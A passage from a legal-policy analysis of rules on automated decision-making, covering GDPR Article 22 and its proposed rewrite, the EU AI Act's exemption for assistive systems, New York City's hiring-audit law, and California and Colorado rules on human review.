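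The CJEU suggested that a company could explain a result by telling the person how far different data would have changed it. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The bureau can no longer settle the matter by invoking secrecy, as SCHUFA tried to do with OQ.

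Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with a score of 480, and the bureau tells her that an unpaid bill lowered her score by 40 points. She can check whether the bill was hers, but she still doesn't know whether it led to the refusal, because that depends on how the lender used the score. The bill was decisive if the lender rejects everyone below 500, but it made no difference if the lender had already refused her because of her income.

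The lender can still withhold that part by saying that an employee decided, since the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic covers only automated decisions. The right therefore helps least with the evidence an applicant needs to prove strong reliance. The EU's new credit directive partly solves this problem for consumer loans, because its right to an explanation applies even if an employee made the final decision. The directive doesn't help people rejected by a phone company or landlord.

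### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. The new version replaces the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a firm may base a significant decision solely on automated processing "only where" one of the existing exceptions applies. Read literally, this is still a prohibition with exceptions.

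The larger change is to the exception for contracts. A firm that relies on it must currently show that the automated decision is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract, and a strict regulator can reply that a person could have decided instead. Under the Commission's version, the exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

The invented lender from earlier receives 500,000 applications a year. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 41,700 hours, or 26 full-time employees at 1,600 hours each. A person could clearly make these decisions, so a strict regulator might say that automation is merely cheaper. The lender would answer that customers expect a reply within seconds and that it could not offer the same product by hand. Under the Commission's version, the lender would no longer lose the exception simply because it could have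 hired the 26 people.

The amendment might also help credit bureaus. A bureau has no loan contract with the applicant, but the exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could arguably mean the lender. The bureau would still have to show that its score was necessary for the loan. The Commission's proposal would leave the SCHUFA ruling in place, because it keeps the word "decision", but it would make the automated decisions that the ruling brought under Article 22 easier to justify.

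The main argument for the change is legal certainty. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the point about contracts the Commission's "most useful clarification" of Article 22. Firms would know that they may automate routine contract decisions if they meet the other conditions. They would also have less reason to hire someone to click through decisions just to make them look human. A firm that relies on the exception owes the applicant Article 22's safeguards, while one that successfully claims a person decided does not, so an applicant might well be better off with an openly automated refusal than with token review.

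EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, however, warns that the proposal could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings and recommends leaving Article 22 unchanged. Loans, phone plans, tenancies and most jobs involve contracts, so a broad exception could cover much of what the article now restricts. Human review would then depend on people asking for it, and many don't know they can. The case for the change is stronger in consumer credit, where the new directive guarantees a review on request anyway, than in areas without a similar law. Britain's 2025 reform already goes further than the Commission's proposal.

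Another part of the package could make it harder to find out how a firm reached its decision. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Companies could raise that objection against a rejected applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit, or against the Uber drivers who used their data in employment disputes. The member states' February draft narrowed the rule to cases where the company can demonstrate an "abusive intention", but EDRi still opposes it. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's package weakens employees' data rights.

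The member states' February 2026 draft removed the Commission's amendment to Article 22, and EDRi welcomed the removal. In April a new draft restored the amendment in a weaker form. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the April draft keeps the "right not to be subject" and the existing exceptions, and moves the clarification about contracts into a recital. Barczentewicz found the same approach in the May draft, which also included a request for the European Data Protection Board to set out criteria for decisions under Article 22.

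Barczentewicz objects that recitals are not binding and that the board has tended to read exceptions narrowly. But a recital can matter a good deal in court. The CJEU used one in the SCHUFA case to support its broad reading of "decision", and a lender could use the new recital to argue for a broad reading of "necessary".

The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. According to Barczentewicz, Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the work in Parliament, has been openly sceptical of the package.

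## The EU AI Act's exemption for systems that only assist

A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR can argue that an employee made the decision. That argument helps little under the AI Act, which classifies a system by its purpose rather than by who makes the final decision. But the Act exempts systems that play only a minor part in a decision and lets the provider judge whether its system qualifies, so a company can instead argue that its software only prepares the file.

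### The list and the way off it

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services such as credit, and names specific uses within each. In employment, point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. Software that tracks a company's reputation as an employer relates to employment but is not listed.

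Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026).

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Works out for itself which qualifications the job needs |
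| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Audits anonymised hiring decisions for signs of bias | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommends how to decide the claim |

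The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A procedural task may include sorting, such as grouping school applications by the grade applied for. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, evaluates them and so does not meet the condition. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment, and its output has to be general information, not an evaluation of the case.

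The condition about finished work is hard to apply. The Commission stresses that lawmakers wrote "improve" and not "review", and that an improvement should not change the affected person's legal or economic position. Yet its examples of exempt systems include some that flag errors in finished work. Suppose such a system flags an official's mistake in adding up a claimant's income, and correcting it turns a refusal into a payment. The claimant's position has changed, but it would be odd for the system to lose its exemption because the error it found affected the outcome.

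Pattern detection gives software the largest role of the four exempt uses. The software may compare a finished decision with earlier ones and prompt a person to change it, but only after "proper" human review. The European Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers what the first assessor considered. A provider would therefore lose this exemption over token review, at least if it had designed the system to work that way.

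### Why profiling removes the exemption

A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. The exemption is for software that does not influence the substance of a decision. In hiring or lending, that substance is usually an evaluation of the person, so it makes sense to exclude profiling systems from the exemption.

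This rule probably does more than the four conditions to keep credit scores and candidate rankings on the list. A commentator in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* said the rule "matters enormously" for credit scoring and recruitment.

Software can use personal data without profiling anyone, for example by sorting people by age or height without predicting or judging anything about them. A system can also lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that checks a company's hiring for departures from its usual pattern loses the exemption because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

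### Adding a person, or splitting the system

In paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so "has no effect on the classification". A provider may cite the human role only as evidence that the software's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. It cannot take a system out of the classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

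The Commission applies the exemption strictly in its hiring examples. One tool scores candidates and lists the top five for recruiters. The Commission classifies it as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to their choice. Another tool runs background checks and labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews each file, but an employer with many applicants may drop those labelled "high risk" before anyone opens their files.

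For software that manages existing workers, the Commission counts a system as making decisions even when a person formally decides, if that person "significantly relies" on the output. This resembles the Court of Justice's test in the SCHUFA case, but it applies before anyone has used the system. The provider has to consider what the software is being built to do, so nobody needs a lender's or employer's records of how often staff followed the system's output.

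Paragraph 75 covers systems that are split into modules. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, and exemptions for the separate modules no longer apply. The same is true of AI agents that coordinate with one another, if their linked actions serve a listed purpose. Under paragraph 76, a "genuinely separable" module can still be exempt, provided it neither structures nor feeds outputs that materially influence the examination of a case.

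### One hiring tool in three versions

If a large employer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs and uses a vendor's tool to rank the applicants, the tool is clearly high-risk. Point 4(a) covers ranking candidates, and predicting who will do the job well is profiling. The classification stays the same even if a recruiter reads every file and often disagrees with the ranking, although her review may matter a great deal to the applicants.

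The Commission's hiring examples don't include a tool that only summarizes applications, but several come close. Software that organizes CV information into a searchable database is exempt, and so is software that sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them. Software that assesses how well a candidate's experience fits the job description is high-risk. A tool whose summaries list the same facts about every applicant, such as degrees, employers and dates, therefore looks exempt.

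A summary that a language model writes after reading the job advertisement is different, though the vendor might use the same name for both products. Picking out the "relevant" experience requires a judgement about what is relevant, which is close to labelling the rest less useful. If the summary adds that an applicant has "limited leadership experience", it evaluates her.

The vendor could test whether its summaries influence the outcome by having one recruiter shortlist 20 people from the summaries of 200 applications and another shortlist 20 from the full CVs. Recruiters who read the same CVs also disagree, so the vendor would need to compare the result with the usual overlap between two recruiters who both read full CVs. If that overlap were usually 17 names, and the recruiter with the summaries and the one with the CVs shared only 12, the summaries would be changing who gets an interview.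 The Act does not require such a test. The provider's written assessment has to describe the system's purpose, why it is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone.

Finally, the vendor could split its tool into three modules. An extractor pulls qualifications and years of experience from each CV. A checker compares them with the job's requirements and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". A scheduler then offers interviews, starting with the applicants who have the most confirmations. Each module resembles one of the Commission's examples of exempt systems, which include organising CVs, verifying a lawyer's bar membership and scheduling interviews. But together the modules rank 2,000 people, and under paragraph 75 they are one high-risk system. The scheduler could probably keep its exemption if it received only the names of people recruiters had already chosen.

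The law is less clear when three vendors each sell one module and the employer connects them. The employer, rather than any vendor, has then built the ranking tool, and by giving the modules a new purpose it may legally become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Employers are often badly placed to carry out those duties because they did not write the software and may not know how it works. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible along the supply chain. Until they appear, splitting a tool between companies seems a better way to shift the duties than splitting it within one company.

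### Is the exemption too narrow?

Companies that sell such tools can reasonably complain that the draft leaves very little of the exemption. In hiring, the uses that remain exempt are mostly clerical, such as scheduling, sending acknowledgement emails and checking a credential against a register. The Commission also counts a tool as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the process, which sounds like a lower threshold than the word "materially" in the exemption. A small firm's harmless document sorter could be treated as high-risk because a customer has connected it to a ranking model.

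The complaint about connected modules is the most persuasive. A duplicate detector adds almost no risk to a ranking tool, yet a separate vendor might have to produce paperwork out of proportion to what it sells. Paragraph 76 may spare some of these vendors the paperwork, but the Commission gives them little help in deciding whether their module is "genuinely separable". A narrow exemption could also discourage useful features, such as a note that an applicant's foreign degree is equivalent to the one the job advertisement asks for.

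The complaint is weak for software that ranks or scores people. High-risk status does not ban the software, and point 4(a) covers choosing who gets an interview. If a recruiter's final say were enough to take a tool off the high-risk list, almost no hiring tool would stay on it, since hardly any employer hires without a person involved.

### The provider's word

A provider claiming the exemption assesses its own system, writes down its reasons, registers the system in an EU database and starts selling it. No authority approves the exemption in advance. Section 2.7.4 of the draft, "Protection against circumvention", is a single paragraph that covers only what authorities may do afterwards. National authorities may examine a system's classification, order the provider to comply and require corrective action. They may also fine a provider that misclassified a system to circumvent the rules.

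The fine may not deter a small company. The maximum for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps.

Suppose that full compliance would cost this vendor €400,000, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite. If an authority catches the vendor falsely claiming the exemption, the vendor must pay the €300,000 fine and still comply, for a total of €700,000. If claiming the exemption costs almost nothing, a false claim is cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 400,000 ÷ 700,000, or 57%. If compliance cost only €50,000, the threshold would fall to about 14%. Losing customers after a scandal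 would lower it further.

Those figures assume the maximum fine every time. But the fine described in section 2.7.4 depends on whether the provider meant to circumvent the rules, and a provider with a plausible written assessment can say that it made an honest mistake. If the authority believes it, the provider may only have to do what it should have done at the start.

A provider can avoid even the paperwork required for an exemption by not stating a purpose listed in Annex III. Systems with a listed purpose must be registered if they claim an exemption, but a "general writing assistant" with no listed purpose does not have to be. Classification depends on the purpose the provider states, including in its brochures.

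The Commission has tried to limit this by considering a product's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. If they present the product as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended. For example, a ban on hiring decisions in the terms of service does not help a vendor whose advertisements show a recruiter comparing candidates.

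If a vendor sincerely excludes hiring everywhere, but a manager still pastes 50 CVs into its chatbot and asks for the best five, the employer may have unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act normally requires the original provider to share documents and technical access with the new one, but not if the original provider clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then bear the legal duty without a technical file, and the applicants would have no practical way to discover that a chatbot had ranked them.

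### What the 2026 amendment changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act so that providers would no longer have to register systems they had themselves assessed as exempt. Providers would still have documented their assessments, but only for the authorities. Parliament and the member states kept the register, which they call "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the regulation's preamble.

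Providers no longer have to include in their public entries a summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the countries where they offer the system. The public can still see what a system is for and which condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the condition applies. Authorities can request the full assessment, but trade unions and rejected applicants have no right to do so.

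The missing summaries also make it harder for authorities to choose which systems to inspect. If the register held 1,000 systems and an authority examined 50 at random each year, a given system would have about a 23% chance of being inspected over five years, well below the 57% in the example. An authority could target its inspections better by picking hiring tools whose providers claim they are preparatory, but it would have to request each file to tell weak arguments from strong ones.

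The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the classification rules too, including the exemption, so there are no enforcement cases yet to show how providers use it. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

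The delay also gives vendors more time to use the exemption for systems already on the market. Under the preamble, this exemption covers a whole "type and model", not just the copies already sold. A vendor that lawfully sells its ranking tool to one employer in November 2027 could keep selling it to thousands of others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design did not change significantly. Without significant changes, the tool will presumably lose customers within a few years, so vendors have a strong reason to describe later changes as minor.

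### Guidelines without binding force

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by early December, so the paragraphs on human involvement and split systems could still change.

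Even the final version of the Commission's guidelines will not be binding. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, national authorities are expected to follow it, which would give it considerable weight in practice. But only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The rule on split systems may be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because Article 6 does not mention modules. A vendor could argue that each module is a separate AI system with its own purpose and exemption. The Commission would answer that this reading would defeat the law's purpose, and the court accepted a similar argument when it refused to separate SCHUFA's score from the lender's refusal. That case took just over five years from first complaint to judgment. At the same pace, a dispute that began in December 2027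 would reach a ruling in early 2033.

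## New York City's hiring law and state rules that depend on human discretion

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires bias audits and notices for hiring software. It is not an oversight mandate, because it does not require a person to review the software's decisions. But it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", so an employer can avoid the law by saying that a recruiter makes the decisions. The EU AI Act mostly prevents this because it classifies a hiring tool by its purpose, whereas New York's law depends on how much each employer relies on the tool.

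An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

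Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad ratio. But other US anti-discrimination laws still apply, and under them a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

### How the rules narrowed the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Under the final rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion in only three situations:

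- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had led to.

The wording of the third situation in a 2022 draft was "overrule or modify", but the department later dropped "or modify". Under the draft, a score that moved a candidate from the middle of a recruiter's list to the top would probably have been enough to meet it. Under the final rule, the employer can argue that the score modified the recruiter's view without overruling it.

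The second situation depends on how the tool ranks among the criteria, which can differ from how much it matters. The law does not cover an employer that gives the tool 49% of the weight and an interview 51%. It does cover an employer that uses ten criteria and gives the tool 11% and each of the others slightly less.

Weights on paper can also mislead. Suppose a candidate's final mark is 40% software score and 60% interview rating. The software's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the interviewers give nearly everyone a similar rating, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two are unrelated, the software's share of the variation in final marks is

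(0.4 × 20)² ÷ [(0.4 × 20)² + (0.6 × 5)²] = 64 ÷ 73

or about 88%. The software largely decides who comes out on top, yet the employer can say that the interview counts for more. The rules don't explain how to measure weight.

Employers have a harder time taking early screening out of the law's scope. The city's guidance counts screening as an employment decision, so an employer whose software rejects applicants before anyone considers other factors is relying on the software alone.

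The law also covers only some jobs and applicants. According to the guidance, it covers jobs located at an office in the city at least part of the time, remote jobs associated with an office there, and employment agencies located in the city. A New Jersey resident who applies for a job in Manhattan benefits from the audit but has no right to a notice. A Brooklyn resident who applies directly for a remote job attached to an office in Newark has neither protection. An employer could therefore take a remote job out of scope at almost no cost by attaching it to an office outside the city.

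Under the law, a "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific position. The law therefore doesn't cover software that searches a database of CVs and picks whom to invite, even though the people it passes over may never hear of the job. This gap in coverage could attract employers who want to avoid audits.

### What 391 employers posted

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers posting both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

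These numbers do not give a rate of non-compliance. An employer may post nothing because it uses no such tool, because its recruiters' judgment outweighs the software's output, because it has never heard of the law, or because it is breaking it. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is complying.

The number of the 391 employers covered by the law is unknown. If it covered 5% of them, or about 20, then 18 audits would be nearly full compliance. If it covered half, 18 audits would be about 9% compliance. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, which makes 5% hard to believe, but they do not show how much weight employers give the software.

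The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some of these may have redescribed their decisions to fit the rules, and others may never have used a scoring tool. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely "solely" on software, which would not be enough to exempt them.

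Some employers probably don't publish their audits because the results are bad. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market would fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue. The researchers say their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

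The sample was also limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants.

*Null Compliance* recommends basing the law's scope on a system's purpose. Any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would then need an audit, whatever the employer said about how it used the result. The absence of a published audit would be much more informative, since an outsider would need to know only whether the employer had such a tool.

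As the study acknowledges, the present design does have the advantage of giving employers a reason to rely less on software, and some may really do so. One company told the researchers that, to comply with the law, it did not use these tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether its New York applicants are better off, because nobody has to audit human recruiters for bias.

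### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

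The 17 violations were only potential, and one company may account for several. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that they concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers already known to have published audits, so it was checking employers that had at least acted as if the law applied to them. An employer could stay out of this review by publishing nothing.

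For everyone else, the department waited for complaints. It received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department nevertheless told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The shortage of complaints is weak support for this view, partly because of the hotline and partly because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her, let alone how much the score counted. Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources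 for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

*Null Compliance* went further and said that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's audit found instead that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

### What silence costs an employer

A first violation costs an employer up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Missing notices could add to this, because the law treats them as separate violations.

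In the escape condition from the first section, the employer now saves the cost of an annual audit instead of the cost of many human reviews. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the audit costs $20,000 and a lawyer charges $5,000 for a memo explaining why the law does not apply. If the memo is wrong and the employer would pay the theoretical maximum, silence is cheaper whenever the yearly chance of a sanction is below

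(20,000 − 5,000) ÷ 547,500

or 2.7%. The Comptroller's findings give a rough idea of that chance. If all 17 potential problems were real, the department caught about one in 17, or 6%, of the breaches in the files it examined. At that rate it would have to examine about 47% of covered employers every year to make silence unprofitable. If it caught every breach it looked at, examining 3% of them would be enough.

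The maximum fine is also unrealistic. An employer fined for 30 days of violations would owe $44,000, which raises the threshold to 34%. At that threshold, a department that catches 6% of breaches would not deter this employer even if it examined every employer in the city.

An employer that skips the audit may save more than the fee, because it also avoids disclosing an embarrassing ratio to people who might sue. But a discrimination case could expose the missing audit and damage the employer's reputation. These considerations don't apply to an employer that gives its software 49% of the weight in a decision, because it can lawfully skip the audit.

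The city has promised to improve its enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. The demonstrations could help a lot, because an employer's website does not show how much weight the employer gives a score. But the department declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for possible violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

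The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, now explains what people can complain about and how to file a complaint online. In August 2026, the page still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, and it listed no new rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, and that study may lead to changes.

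### California and Colorado

Two states will apply broader rules from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes their thresholds as "vastly different". The thresholds differ partly in what a human decision-maker has to do.

California's rules, issued under its consumer privacy law, cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A firm that uses covered technology must tell people about it and let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A firm avoids them if the person who decides knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

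Under California's rules as written, a firm therefore can't use token human review to avoid the duties attached to automated decisions. It can either have a person actually review every case or automate the decision and accept those duties. Both choices give the applicant some protection, which New York City's rules don't guarantee.

Colorado passed a wide-ranging AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people an opportunity for "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. This oversight mandate applies if the technology "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

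| | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Output "materially influences" the decision |
| **What puts a firm outside** | Another criterion has at least equal weight, and the output overrules nobody | An informed person with authority analyses the output and other relevant information | The output was trivial or did not affect the outcome; draft rules presume influence in many cases |
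| **Who checks** | City department, mostly after complaints | State privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general only |
| **Applies from** | 2023 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a hiring manager sees that software has scored an applicant 35 out of 100. She reads the CV, also finds the applicant weak, and rejects him. If she understands the score and could have ignored it, California's rules probably don't apply. New York City's probably don't either, provided she gives the score no more weight than the CV. In Colorado, the answer depends on rules the attorney general has been drafting since the summer.

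The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of a rule in August. Both would presume material influence if the software produced a score or recommendation about the applicant, the manager saw that output or received files the software had screened, and the decision matched the output. They differ in how the firm could rebut that presumption.

Under the first version, a factor is trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". To establish this, the firm could show that the manager recorded her own judgment before she saw the score, that she never saw it, or that she decided on another documented ground, such as a fixed minimum grade. This would be hard to show for the manager in the example, because she already knew the score was 35 when she read the CV.

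Under the second version, the firm could show that the manager independently reviewed other substantial information, that this information supported her decision, and that she had the expertise and authority to make it. She would probably meet this test. But people who know a score often find reasons to agree with it, and a weak CV offers plenty. The second version could therefore exempt a firm even when the score had influenced how the manager read the CV.

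The first version is better at separating real judgment from rationalisation, because it rewards a record made before the software could influence anyone. But it is slow. Reading each of the 2,000 applications in the earlier hiring example for five minutes before looking at the score would take about 167 hours, and most employers buy such software to avoid that work.

Both versions work well for applicants whom no manager considers. If the software screens out 1,900 of 2,000 applicants, the presumption covers those 1,900 because the tool decided which files the manager could see. A recruiter's careful reading of the remaining 100 files does not help the firm with the applicants who were screened out.

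Colorado's law excludes tools used "solely" to summarize or organize information for human review of administrative processing. The draft rules, however, treat any opinion or characterization as an inference, so the law could still cover a tool whose summary calls an applicant inexperienced. The law also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for decisions the law covers and its terms of use prohibit that use. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants would have a hard time claiming this exclusion, because the employer plainly intends it for that purpose.

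The rules are less settled for decisions split between companies. The August notice includes questions about who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result, and whether a firm should count as using a system that a vendor operates for it. If the final rules don't resolve these questions, each company could say the other is responsible, much as SCHUFA pointed to its customers.

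Enforcement is lenient at first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, and that individuals cannot sue under the act. The grace period does not protect firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it ends in 2030. Until then, a firm that sincerely but wrongly claims to be outside the law can expect to pay nothing the first time the state catches it. The fine in the escape condition is therefore close to zero, and the firm has little reason to check its claim closely.

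### Lobbying over a few words

Business groups have focused on these definitions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, submitted in September 2026, objected that Colorado's definitions were broader than California's and could cover ordinary business activity. After the attorney general issued a revised draft in October, the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) again asked for a narrower presumption of material influence. The Chamber also wanted either a start date at least twelve months after the rules' publication or a grace period from enforcement.

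A good argument for narrowing the presumption is that a decision can agree with a score without depending on it. If software and a manager each reject 90% of applicants and judge independently, they will agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases. The presumption could therefore cover many decisions that the software did not affect.

But as in the Uber cases, only the firm has the records that could show what happened. A presumption that the firm can rebut seems fair, and honest firms would spend less rebutting it if the state accepted a random sample of cases as evidence instead of a file on every applicant.

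EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups instead asked Colorado for stronger rules. Connecticut has its own wording: from October 2027, its law will require notices where a hiring tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. A national employer could therefore use a tool the same way in every state and be covered by the law in only some of them. It might follow the strictest rule everywhere for simplicity, or give its managers different instructions in each state.

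### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has been trying to remove this patchwork of state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's direct effect depends on lawsuits, federal agencies and Congress.

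Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat, the Trump administration's efforts and the EU's decision to delay its AI Act to wider worries about overregulation. Federal pressure may have helped, but it did not start the change. Governor Jared Polis had asked for amendments when he signed the original act in 2024, long before the federal order.

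A private lawsuit has had a more immediate effect. In April 2026 x.AI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued in federal court to block Colorado's 2024 act. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the court made the agreement binding. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. It bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction.

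*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the pause was still in place in early October. The Washington Legal Foundation had described "continued federal uncertainty" in August. In late November, both California's and Colorado's rules were still due to apply from 1 January. If the court has not ruled by then, Colorado firms will have legal duties that the state cannot enforce. On a literal reading of the order, the attorney general could not punish violations committed during the pause even after it ended.

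## American health insurers, physician-review laws and the plans that states cannot reach

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment as medically unnecessary. This duty applies whether or not the insurer uses software, so an insurer can't escape it by saying that its software only assists, as a New York employer can. But the insurer can ask very little of the doctor. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported how Cigna had done this.

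### 1.2 seconds per claim

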